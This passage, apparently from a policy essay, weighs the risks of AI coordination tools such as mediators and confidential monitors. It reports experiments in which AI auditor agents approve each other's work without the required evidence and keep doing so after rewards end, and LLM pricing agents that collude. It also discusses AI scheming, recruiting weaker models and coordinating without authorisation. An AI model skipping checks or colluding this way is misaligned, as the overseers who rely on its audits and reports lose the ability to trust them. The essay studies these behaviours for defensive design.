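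The coordinator is a more serious weakness. A dishonest coordinator can't alter or block votes, but PSE acknowledges that the coordinator sees every vote and could help bribers check how the people they paid had voted. Morgana Proofs' *Problem statement* proposes dividing the job among several parties, so that they could expose votes only by colluding. If each of five operators has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five are corrupt. But if the count needs all five, there is a 41% chance that at least one is corrupt and could block it.

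Removing proof can also make it harder for cartel members to police one another. Idowu and colleagues cite the economist Paul Klemperer's argument that open auctions with rising bids are especially vulnerable to collusion, because bidders can use their bids to signal to one another and can punish a cheat immediately. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can secretly break the agreement and win before the others can respond.

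However, a secret ballot prevents people from proving how they voted, and many good arrangements need that kind of proof. Voters couldn't hold legislators to their promises if legislators voted in secret, and an arms treaty is worth little if neither side can show that it has complied. Secrecy therefore suits votes in which people should follow their own views, but not promises that other people rely on.

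### What the tool passes between rivals

American courts have reached different results on hotel-pricing software partly because of allegations that a vendor pooled rivals' private data. The simplest way for a vendor to avoid this problem is to keep each client's records in a separate system and calculate that client's prices using only those records and public information.

A vendor's program has to calculate each hotel's price without using its rivals' records, because the price can reveal what is in those records even when they are hidden. Suppose the program recommends $120 a room to a hotel only when its two rivals are nearly full. A manager who receives that recommendation learns that the rivals are nearly full, even though she never sees their bookings.

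An arms inspector can't work this way, because state B hires the inspector to learn something about state A. The agreement can limit the inspector's answer to whether A has stayed below 200 missiles. But two cement makers could misuse an equally narrow answer, such as whether one of them had sold below their agreed price. The tool therefore needs a rule about which questions it will answer, as well as a limit on how much information it gives.

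The main drawback of separating data is worse forecasts. A vendor that sees bookings across a whole city can notice a fall in demand sooner, and its clients may then cut their prices sooner. Separating all data would also be dangerous, because hospitals need to share reports of harmful drug reactions quickly and AI developers need to warn one another about accidents. A tool could pass on such warnings at once while blocking current prices, planned output and customer lists.

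Even complete separation wouldn't prevent all collusion, because language models can keep prices high using only public prices, and some cartels prefer that members not see one another's figures. Separation is most useful for stopping a vendor from becoming the hub of a cartel, and less useful against firms that can coordinate without a hub.

### Who runs the tool and who checks it

A vendor paid 2% of its clients' revenue earns more when they all raise prices and their revenue goes up. A flat fee removes that incentive, although clients may still prefer the vendor that makes them the most money. A war mediator funded by one side has a similar conflict of interest. For high-stakes negotiations, Forethought suggests a mediator with transparent code and cryptographic security, so that the parties don't have to trust its operator.

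Outsiders can also watch the process. Idowu and colleagues describe independent monitors who sit in on meetings about public construction contracts to make sure that nobody makes a side deal. Some agencies regularly rotate their staff, because regulators who work with the same companies for years can come to see things as the companies do. But each extra observer might leak information, so the parties may tell a closely watched mediator less.

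Access involves a similar compromise. Wide access helps with charter tech, because courts and opposition parties can then look for the same loopholes the government is looking for. But a mediator open to anonymous users would be convenient for criminals, so its operator might check identities and keep the price low enough for a tenants' association to afford.

#### When AI checkers stop checking

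An AI auditor can't protect outsiders if it approves work without examining it. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with a game designed by Shi and colleagues. Two AI agents work together for ten rounds. In each round, each agent completes a task and then checks the other's work. An agent may accept the work only after reading the full log of how it was done, but the agents' messages are too short to carry the log. The rules therefore require them to reject the work every time.

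After each decision, each agent learned whether the other's work was correct. It was correct 87% of the time, so an agent that followed the rules usually learned that its decision was wrong. An agent earned 10 points when its decision matched the quality of the work, so accepting without looking earned an average of 8.7 points and rejecting earned 1.3. When Shi and colleagues ran the game with ten models, the agents began accepting each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs.

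A penalty for accepting bad work has to be surprisingly large to change this. Suppose an agent gains 1 for a correct decision and loses 1 for a wrong one, with an extra penalty λ if it accepts bad work. If the work is correct with probability p, accepting it unseen pays on average unless

λ ≥ (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

The extra penalty must be about 11 when work is correct 87% of the time and 196 when it is correct 99% of the time, so the better agents are at their tasks, the harder it is to make them check.

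Luo and colleagues instead trained a model with rewards for using evidence. An agent that had received the log gained 1 point for a correct decision and lost 1 for a wrong one. Without the log, it got 0 for rejecting the work and lost 1 for accepting it, even if the work was good. Before training, both agents accepted unchecked work in 65% of rounds. Afterwards they did so in 1%, with no detectable drop in their performance on their own tasks. They still accepted work when the log could get through, so they hadn't just learned to reject everything.

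This is a strong result, but it comes from training a single model. Ordinary software could compare the text to check whether a log had arrived. An arms auditor would need to check whether the log was genuine, which is much harder.

Once agents have stopped checking each other's work, it is hard to make them start again. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) let pairs of agents develop this habit in a version of the same game and then changed the conditions. When he told them that rewards had ended, the three models he tested still accepted each other's unchecked work in 56%, 97% and 100% of rounds. Replacing one agent didn't make the other start checking again. If the rewards continued, the new agent usually stopped checking too, even when it was a different model.

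Erasing both agents' memories worked much better and ended the habit in every case, as did letting the agents send complete logs. With the logs available, the agents accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. An organisation that uses AI auditors should therefore make sure the auditors can get the evidence its rules demand, and shouldn't score an honest "I can't tell" as a mistake. It could also start each audit with a fresh copy of the auditor, though that copy would have no experience of how the client hides things.

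### Rewards for breaking a harmful deal

Leniency programmes encourage companies to betray a cartel, but an employee who knows about the cartel may have different interests from her employer. Suppose reporting it would cost her $800,000 in lost earnings, and the law would pay her 10% of a $20 million fine if the case succeeded. She would gain on average only if the chance of success were above 40%. If a protected reporting channel halved her expected loss, that threshold would fall to 20%.

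Idowu and colleagues cite evidence from American financial regulation that paying informers a share of the fines can substantially increase the number of good tips. Rewards can also attract false reports from people who want the money or dislike a colleague. Paying only after a successful case discourages such reports, but it can leave an honest informer without income for years.

Informers also threaten good agreements that depend on confidentiality. A diplomat may not speak frankly if an assistant can sell his words to a newspaper. Rewarding only reports of illegal agreements, and sending those reports to an investigator instead of the public, would protect most legitimate talks.

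AI agents could become informers too. Idowu and colleagues propose that a trading platform give the most generous treatment to the first agent that reports a collusive scheme and hands over its records. But an AI agent doesn't have a career or a prison sentence to worry about, and its owner can replace it with a slightly altered copy with a clean record, so the rewards and penalties would probably have to apply to the owner.

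An AI delegate that might report its own user would also lose that user's trust. This matters most in a dictatorship, where the law may treat a peaceful opposition meeting as a conspiracy. Under a more cautious design, the delegate would refuse to help, explain why, and leave any report to a person.

#### Undoing a deal after it succeeds

Informers won't expose every harmful deal, so Buterin also wants people outside a deal to be able to reverse it. His main example is Steem, a blockchain-based social network that faced a hostile takeover. Its users copied the software and records to a new network called Hive, but largely deleted the coins that had been used to vote for the takeover. The takeover's backers lost money, while other users kept theirs.

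This remedy mainly suits software, since customers can't copy physical assets such as a cement factory. Users of a mediation service could leave a corrupt operator if they could take their contracts and records elsewhere. But a majority could use the same power to confiscate an innocent minority's property, and Hive is only one case.

### What the AI refuses to do

An AI company can train its models to refuse to help with certain deals. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to help anyone gain power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. It compares Claude to the soldiers, officials and employees whose cooperation such projects have traditionally needed. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts or elections can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.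 OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, include a general rule against taking part in illegal activity.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that developers design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws even when their users order them not to. They are especially concerned about governments that replace officials with AI "henchmen" willing to break the law. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders because they fear prison, but an AI agent has no such fear, so developers would have to build in the refusal.

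A rule based on law and a rule based on legitimacy prevent different abuses. A president who uses neglected legal powers to harass his opponents may be acting lawfully, so only a legitimacy rule would lead the model to refuse to help him. A law-following model would refuse to help with price-fixing, which is clearly illegal, but a legitimacy rule might not cover a small cartel that is unlikely to take over a country. The law-following model might also refuse to help citizens resist a tyrant who had banned all opposition.

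Neither rule works if the AI can't recognise what it is helping with. A seller who asks how to respond to a competitor's price may be competing or keeping to a secret agreement. Plotters can divide a plan into requests that each look harmless. A model that refused everything suspicious would frustrate many honest users, including economists who study cartels and officers who plan defences against coups. People who run an open model on their own computers can often train it to stop refusing.

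### Do written rules stop AI agents from colluding?

Experiments on simulated markets suggest that telling AI agents not to collude is much less effective than changing what they earn. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated two firms run by language models, each deciding how much to make of two products. Such firms can collude by each taking one product and leaving the other to their rival. The study tested six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 90 runs under each of three conditions.

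In the first condition, the firms had no rules about collusion. In the second, their instructions contained a written ban. In the third, software monitored the market and enforced public rules. It first issued warnings, then fined firms 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend them as a last resort. Firms that returned to competing could earn credits that reduced their fines.

On a scale from 0 to 4, the average collusion score was 3.10 without rules, 3.02 with the written ban and 1.82 with enforcement. Severe collusion occurred in 50%, 44% and 6% of runs, respectively. The written ban lowered Grok-4 Fast's score from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60, so a company couldn't rely on such a ban without testing it on its own model.

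Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues base the fines on a simple condition. If colluding adds Δπ to a firm's profit each round, and a penalty worth S follows with probability p, collusion doesn't pay when

pS ≥ Δπ.

If collusion brings a firm an extra $100 a round and the chance of a penalty is one in four, the penalty must be at least $400 to offset the expected gain. But the threat alone wasn't enough in the experiment. The software imposed 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or penalty.

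The result may also be weaker than it looks. The enforcement software checked whether firms specialised in one product or dominated its sales, and the researchers scored collusion by the same signs. A firm could therefore improve its score by learning what the software checked for. Combined profits were 16% lower than in the market without rules, but fines account for part of that drop, so it doesn't measure how much buyers gained.

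#### Warnings, damages and a new competitor

Garra tested three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1 pricing agents. The first was a warning in the agents' instructions that someone was monitoring the market. The second reduced each firm's profit by the damages it could expect to pay, which grew the longer it overcharged. Garra showed the agents their reduced profits but not the formula. The third added another seller that set random prices close to the competitive level.

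Another approach is to retrain the agent. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of GPT-4o on choices from simple economic games. One version learned to maximise its own payoff. The other learned to give weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it did, an idea from the philosopher Immanuel Kant. Copies of each version then set prices in the same market that Garra used.

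The table puts both experiments on one scale, where 0% is the competitive price and 100% is the monopoly price. The two prompts are the profit prompt and the undercutting prompt from the earlier pricing experiments.

| Pricing agents | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, no remedy | 57% | −17% |
| DeepSeek, written warning | 24% | −4% |
| DeepSeek, expected damages | 8% | −9% |
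| DeepSeek, extra seller | −37% | −57% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 81% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, trained to be self-interested | 56% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, trained on moral preferences | 37% | −8% |

Garra ran each combination only seven times and Lu and colleagues only three, so small differences are weak evidence. With the profit prompt, six of Garra's seven runs still ended above the competitive price after a warning, compared with three of seven under expected damages. Adding a seller had the largest effect, but the new seller took customers as well as disrupting any coordination. A real regulator would also have to find or pay for a new competitor, and prices below the competitive level could eventually drive firms out of the market.

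The results of the moral training are encouraging but hard to explain. After a partner cooperated in the training games, the moral agent cooperated 89% of the time on average, and the self-interested agent never did. But two sellers who ask what would happen if both acted alike should choose the monopoly price, because it gives them the highest joint profit. They would have a moral reason to charge less only if they also considered the buyers, and the training games included no one in that position. Training AI systems to cooperate with one another could therefore make some collusion worse, even though it didn't in this small test.

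Penalties don't always work either. In the checking game, Cahyono took 10 points from agents each time they accepted work without the log, with no significant effect. A message that also named the violation reduced unlogged acceptances to 19% of rounds in one model, but only to 82% and 86% in the others. Those agents had learned to collude before the penalties began, whereas the market penalties applied from the start. This may explain the difference, though the tasks and models also differed.

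Enforcement is harder outside a simulation. Garra could calculate the competitive price exactly from the market's formula, but a regulator watching real cement makers doesn't know their costs.

### What each choice costs

| Choice | Abuse it hinders | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the terms but hide the data | Secret cartels | Some sensitive talks and plans by vulnerable groups |
| Make votes impossible to prove | Vote-buying and threats | The ability to check how a representative voted |
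| Keep rivals' data apart | A vendor acting as a cartel's hub | Better forecasts from combined data |
| Use independent operators and auditors | An operator that favours its paying clients | Lower costs and some frankness |
| Reward and protect informers | Cartels and plots with several members | Some trust in confidential talks |
| Train the AI to refuse | Help with illegal deals or seizures of power | Help for honest users who look suspicious |
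| Penalise suspicious results | Tacit collusion among pricing agents | Some profits of honest firms that look collusive |

### A mediator for a ceasefire but not a cartel

An AI mediator that could help either two commanders or two cement makers would need some changes to serve only the commanders. The new version could work like this:

1. Both sides register under their real names with a host that neither controls, such as a neutral state. The mediator accepts only disputes about armed conflict.
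2. Each commander privately gives the mediator their possible concessions and supply figures, which it doesn't pass to the other side.
3. The mediator shows its draft in confidence to people who represent civilians in the area. They can object to terms such as expelling residents or blocking food.
4. Once both commanders sign, the host publishes the terms. The mediator checks compliance only with published terms, so it won't help with a secret side deal.
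5. The mediator deletes the supply figures. The host keeps a record of refused requests, which an independent auditor can inspect.

If the cement makers ask this mediator for a price, it refuses. They might disguise a plan to divide the country between two sellers as one to divide it between two armies, since the boundaries would look similar, and call their sales regions "sectors" and their spare capacity "supplies". But they would have to register under their real names, and the host would publish a map showing which company had agreed to stay out of the south, which their customers could use as evidence in court.

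The cement makers could still ask an open model to suggest a price, or agree on one in person. But they would need someone to check for secret discounts, and this mediator won't do that unless they publish the deal.

Commanders can also collude, for example by agreeing to stop fighting each other so that both can attack a third group, or to share the money they extort from a town. The civilian representatives offer some protection, but only if they speak for the people at risk and neither commander can threaten them. The third group may have no representative at the talks, so the host should also ask who else the freed troops could attack.

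The safeguards might also discourage some commanders from negotiating. Suppose the original mediator would arrange 50 ceasefires and 50 cartels, while the new one would arrange 45 ceasefires and 5 cartels. The new design prevents nine cartels for each ceasefire it loses, so it is better only if losing a ceasefire does less harm than nine cartels. That may not be true of a ceasefire that saves hundreds of lives. The host should therefore rely mainly on rules that commanders will hardly notice, such as restricting the mediator to armed conflict. If early consultation would wreck fragile talks, the two sides could first agree to a pause of a few days, and the civilian representatives could see the draft agreement before the ceasefire becomes permanent.

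## Should these tools be built sooner, later or not at all?

Nobody has yet built a mediator with all of these safeguards. Forethought wants people to start on some coordination tools now. It expects better coordination to help people trade, avoid wars and resist exploitation, and suspects that the world can't get safely through the arrival of very capable AI without it. It also thinks the tools are so useful that someone is almost certain to build them eventually. People who start early can influence which versions exist, how seriously their makers take the dangers, and how soon the public gets access. Some versions, such as open facilitation and widely available charter tech, seem to carry little risk.

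This is an argument for speeding up selected tools. Forethought calls speeding up all of them "somewhat fraught". It isn't confident which versions are best, and says it hasn't seen convincing analysis from anyone else. Judging this is difficult partly because people disagree about who should have power. For example, if easier coordination let small groups rival governments, some people would welcome that and others would dread it.

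The ideas are also mostly untested. One of the authors told a reader that the team hadn't built simple prototypes, although some participants in a fellowship that two team members helped run had. The author thought a quick prototype would mainly show whether today's models are already useful with little extra work.

### Does the world need the tools?

The boldest claim in the case is that coordination tools may be nearly necessary for AI developers to stop racing. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asks what exactly makes such coordination so hard, since four of the people who seem caught up in the race also say AI poses a huge and imminent risk.

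Events since then partly support her. In September 2026 the heads of several leading developers publicly backed slowing down together, and they didn't need an AI mediator to find that they agreed. They still faced problems with competition law and enforcement, and they had no way to check what rivals were doing, especially abroad. Negotiation software can't change competition law. Confidential monitoring could help them check on rivals, but Forethought considers it the hardest of its six technologies to build, so it may come too late for the first agreements.

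### Does inevitability justify hurrying?

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy, argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in the same order whatever anyone decides. On this view, people can only choose whether to speed this up or wait for others to do it. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, objects that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. He also points out that governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* objects on political grounds that talk of inevitability turns people into passive witnesses.

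Forethought makes a weaker claim than Mechanize. Its argument requires that the tools are likely to be built even if some developers hold back, and that early builders can still change them. Both can be true, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt claim only "some flexibility" over timing.

Suppose a careless version of a tool would do 4 units of harm a year, and a careful version 2 units of good. If nobody hurries, the careless version arrives in five years. An early project would bring the tool forward to year three. With probability s, its careful version becomes the standard. Otherwise competitors copy the technique and drop the safeguards. Over ten years, doing nothing costs 20 units, and the project is worth

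14s − 28(1 − s).

The project is the better choice if s is above 19%. If nobody else would ever build the tool, doing nothing has a value of 0, and s has to be above 67%. An early project is therefore much easier to justify if someone else will build the tool anyway, though its builders still need a reasonable chance of setting the standard.

Some of these tools are more likely to be built than others. Forethought expects businesses to pay for facilitation, negotiation, arbitration and networking, but doubts that they will pay enough for confidential monitoring. The argument that someone will build these tools anyway is therefore weakest for confidential monitoring, which is one of the tools a cartel would most want.

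The British government is already funding work of this kind through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) describes a £49.8 million programme to help AI agents deal securely with strangers. ARIA's *Programme thesis Scaling Trust* includes the condition that the result be "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". If the programme meets that condition, ARIA can't excuse any harm by saying the tools were coming anyway. ARIA is funding open-source software, which outsiders can inspect for flaws but cartels can also download.

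Early builders may also find it hard to keep their methods away from people with worse aims. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought the parts of technology were too intertwined for anyone to suppress only the harmful ones. He wrote that even attempts to keep military science separate from open science succeeded for perhaps half a decade. Software that mediates ceasefires could, with small changes, mediate for a cartel. It also doesn't replace a cartel's existing mediator the way a solar farm replaces a coal plant, so renewable energy is a misleading comparison. Still, a five-year lead might be enough if the most important agreements have to be made within that time.

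### Who would benefit first?

Forethought worries that the tools will mainly serve the wealthy, and it expects diplomats to adopt them more slowly than businesses. A builder who follows demand would therefore probably help companies before tenants or peace negotiators.

In the earlier example of falling coordination costs, the cartel formed after costs fell by just over 10%, while the thousand residents needed them to fall by more than half. If costs fall by ten percentage points a year, the cartel exists for about four years before the residents' association forms. If costs fall twice as fast, that period shrinks to about two years but starts sooner. Cutting costs only for the residents, if possible, would avoid it altogether.

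Some tools mainly help large groups because they save work that small groups rarely have to do. Software that interviews 300 people and drafts a statement would help a tenants' association a lot, but two cement makers fixing prices would gain little from it because they can talk over lunch. Confidential monitoring would help them much more, since their hardest task is checking for secret discounts. When deciding which tools to support, funders could ask whose hardest task each one makes easier.

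This test isn't perfect, since large groups can also harm outsiders, as the residents did when they kept out a drug treatment clinic. But it gives funders a more definite criterion than a general preference for responsible builders.

### How much can open tools do?

Forethought regards confidential tools as the most dangerous, so it matters how much of the benefit depends on them.

| Benefit | What open tools could do | What would still need secrecy |
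|---|---|---|
| Large groups resist exploitation | Map opinions and collect public pledges | Protecting people who fear retaliation |
| Public institutions become more honest | Compare official claims with published data | Searching internal records |
| Small contracts become worthwhile | Publish arbitrators' reasoning and past rulings | Handling trade secrets used as evidence |
| AI developers slow down | Publish safety standards and test results | Checking training without exposing designs |
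| States avoid war | Publish the terms of a treaty | Hearing concessions and inspecting weapons |

Open tools could achieve a lot within a country. Forethought suggests, for instance, a public tracker that compares government agencies' claims about their spending and performance with official statistics. It wouldn't need access to private files, but it couldn't have exposed the faults in the Post Office's Horizon system, because the evidence was in an internal log.

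The benefits at the bottom of the table are the largest and depend most on secrecy. Building only open tools would therefore avoid much of the danger, but it would also give up the benefits that most justify building coordination technology. Human diplomats and inspectors could still do the secret work, as they do now.

### When the intermediary is the weak point

Readers of Forethought's catalogue pointed out that the tool itself could be corrupt, whereas most worries about misuse concern people who use a working tool for bad ends. An AI tool that negotiates for people, settles their disputes and keeps profiles of what they want would give great influence to anyone who could manipulate it, or to an AI system with aims of its own.

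One author agreed that scheming by the AI itself was a serious concern, but thought that human tampering needed more attention for now. Many of the tools could run on models not much stronger than today's, while effective scheming would take much more capable systems. In July 2026, however, AI agents coordinated without authorisation, so builders shouldn't leave the risk of scheming until later.

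#### Who owns the rails?

Even a system that works honestly gives its operator power. A reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that power will concentrate in the "coordination layer", where someone decides which trade-offs people see and which agreements become final, much as the owners of financial infrastructure shape markets. Forethought's podcast episode *AI for Civilizational Sanity* describes a move from separate tools to background infrastructure. If that happened, a bad operator could become as hard to leave as the banking system.

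Forethought notes that networking software could be centralised or decentralised, and that people could more easily move a decentralised version elsewhere, but it doesn't know which would be better overall. A decentralised registry has no single owner who could abuse it, but nobody can easily remove a criminal group from it.

#### Many tools, one model

Tools built on the same model share its failures and biases, so it matters whether people would notice them. The team answered that people will notice some of them as they go and can then correct the models or their instructions, and that tests of AI systems' honesty would help. But Anthropic's office market showed that people won't always notice.

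One author suggested running older, cheaper models alongside newer ones and investigating any discrepancy. Suppose a new model gives biased rulings in 50 of 1,000 disputes, and an older one gives the same biased ruling in half of them. Comparing the two will expose 25 of the biased rulings and miss the other 25. If the older model also differs on 10% of the sound rulings because it is less capable, investigators will have 120 cases to examine, of which about one in five will involve bias. That could be worthwhile for a treaty but too expensive for a $5,000 contract. Models also give inconsistent answers, as they often did when researchers asked them the same question about a nuclear crisis five times.

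#### AI systems that cooperate against their users

Another reader feared that a capable AI with harmful aims might easily coordinate with weaker, obedient ones. Putting AI delegates throughout the economy would give it more such systems to work with, just as digital banking gave hackers more targets. The reader added that society could become more vulnerable even if AI systems were no better at cooperating with one another than with people.

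This complicates the proposal to use old models as checkers, because an old, obedient model may be easy for a stronger one to persuade. The two models should therefore examine the evidence separately and have no way to exchange messages. A human would then have to investigate serious disagreements, since asking the models to settle them would require letting them communicate.

#### Would honest delegates lose?

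If a delegate has to tell the truth and keep its promises while the human it negotiates with can exaggerate or back out, people might refuse to use it, or demand one that lies. One of the catalogue's authors replied that a delegate can withhold information without lying, and that being unable to lie may help its user. A system that has handled thousands of negotiations can earn a reputation for honesty that few individuals could match. That advantage comes from many people relying on the same system, which also makes its failures widespread.

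### Three policies

| Policy | What it assumes | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up selected tools | Builders can identify the good versions and influence what others build | Competitors copy the method without the safeguards |
| Build only transparent tools | Open versions provide enough of the benefit | Others build the confidential versions with less care |
| Wait for law and security | Both will improve during the delay, and others will wait too | Wars or races happen that the tools could have prevented |

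Forethought argues for the first policy, as do Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt. Drago's general case for steering technology supports it too, but he thinks steering takes a lot of money and a clear view of the problems to avoid. Forethought can list the dangers but says it doesn't yet know which designs avoid them. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that badly executed plans to stop AI from concentrating power could backfire at this early stage.

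Forethought comes closest to supporting the second policy when it calls open facilitation and charter tech low-risk, but it doesn't propose limiting development to them. The policy is easiest to defend as a first stage, because outsiders can more easily notice mistakes in an open tool.

The case for waiting comes mostly from work on risky technology in general. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents a model in which expanding a technology slowly lets people learn whether it is harmful before they depend on it. An extended version also accounts for the extra time to write laws and invent safeguards, and for harms that become harder to fix as the technology spreads. According to Bitcoinist, Buterin has argued that accelerating the good in AI isn't enough and that governments must also slow down the bad.

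But waiting can increase the total danger if little improves in the meantime. A 1% monthly risk of disaster adds up to about 11% over one year, while a 0.6% monthly risk adds up to about 19% over three years. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds this effect in a model of AI development. If safety research is a quarter as productive as the model's baseline estimate, a ceiling on risk raises the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. The result depends on how the model scales the danger, and it concerns AI itself rather than coordination tools. With coordination tools, the danger during a delay comes from the wars and races they might have prevented.

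Law may not improve much until there is something to regulate. Casino-hotels used the same pricing software for years before appeals courts ruled on the practice in 2025 and 2026. Security can improve sooner, because researchers can try to forge records or break into a monitoring system long before anyone relies on it for a treaty.

A government can therefore apply different policies to different tools. It could support open facilitation for large groups now, fund research on confidential monitoring, and hold back any finished system until it has passed hard tests. Those tests should cover collusion as well as forgery and leaks. ARIA plans to open a testing arena for AI agents in early 2027, according to its *Scaling Trust* page. Some teams there could use a prototype monitor to enforce a mock arms treaty, while others used it to run a mock cartel and investigators tried to catch them. If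 the cartel teams did better with the monitor than without it, and the treaty teams didn't, that would be a good reason not to release the monitor.
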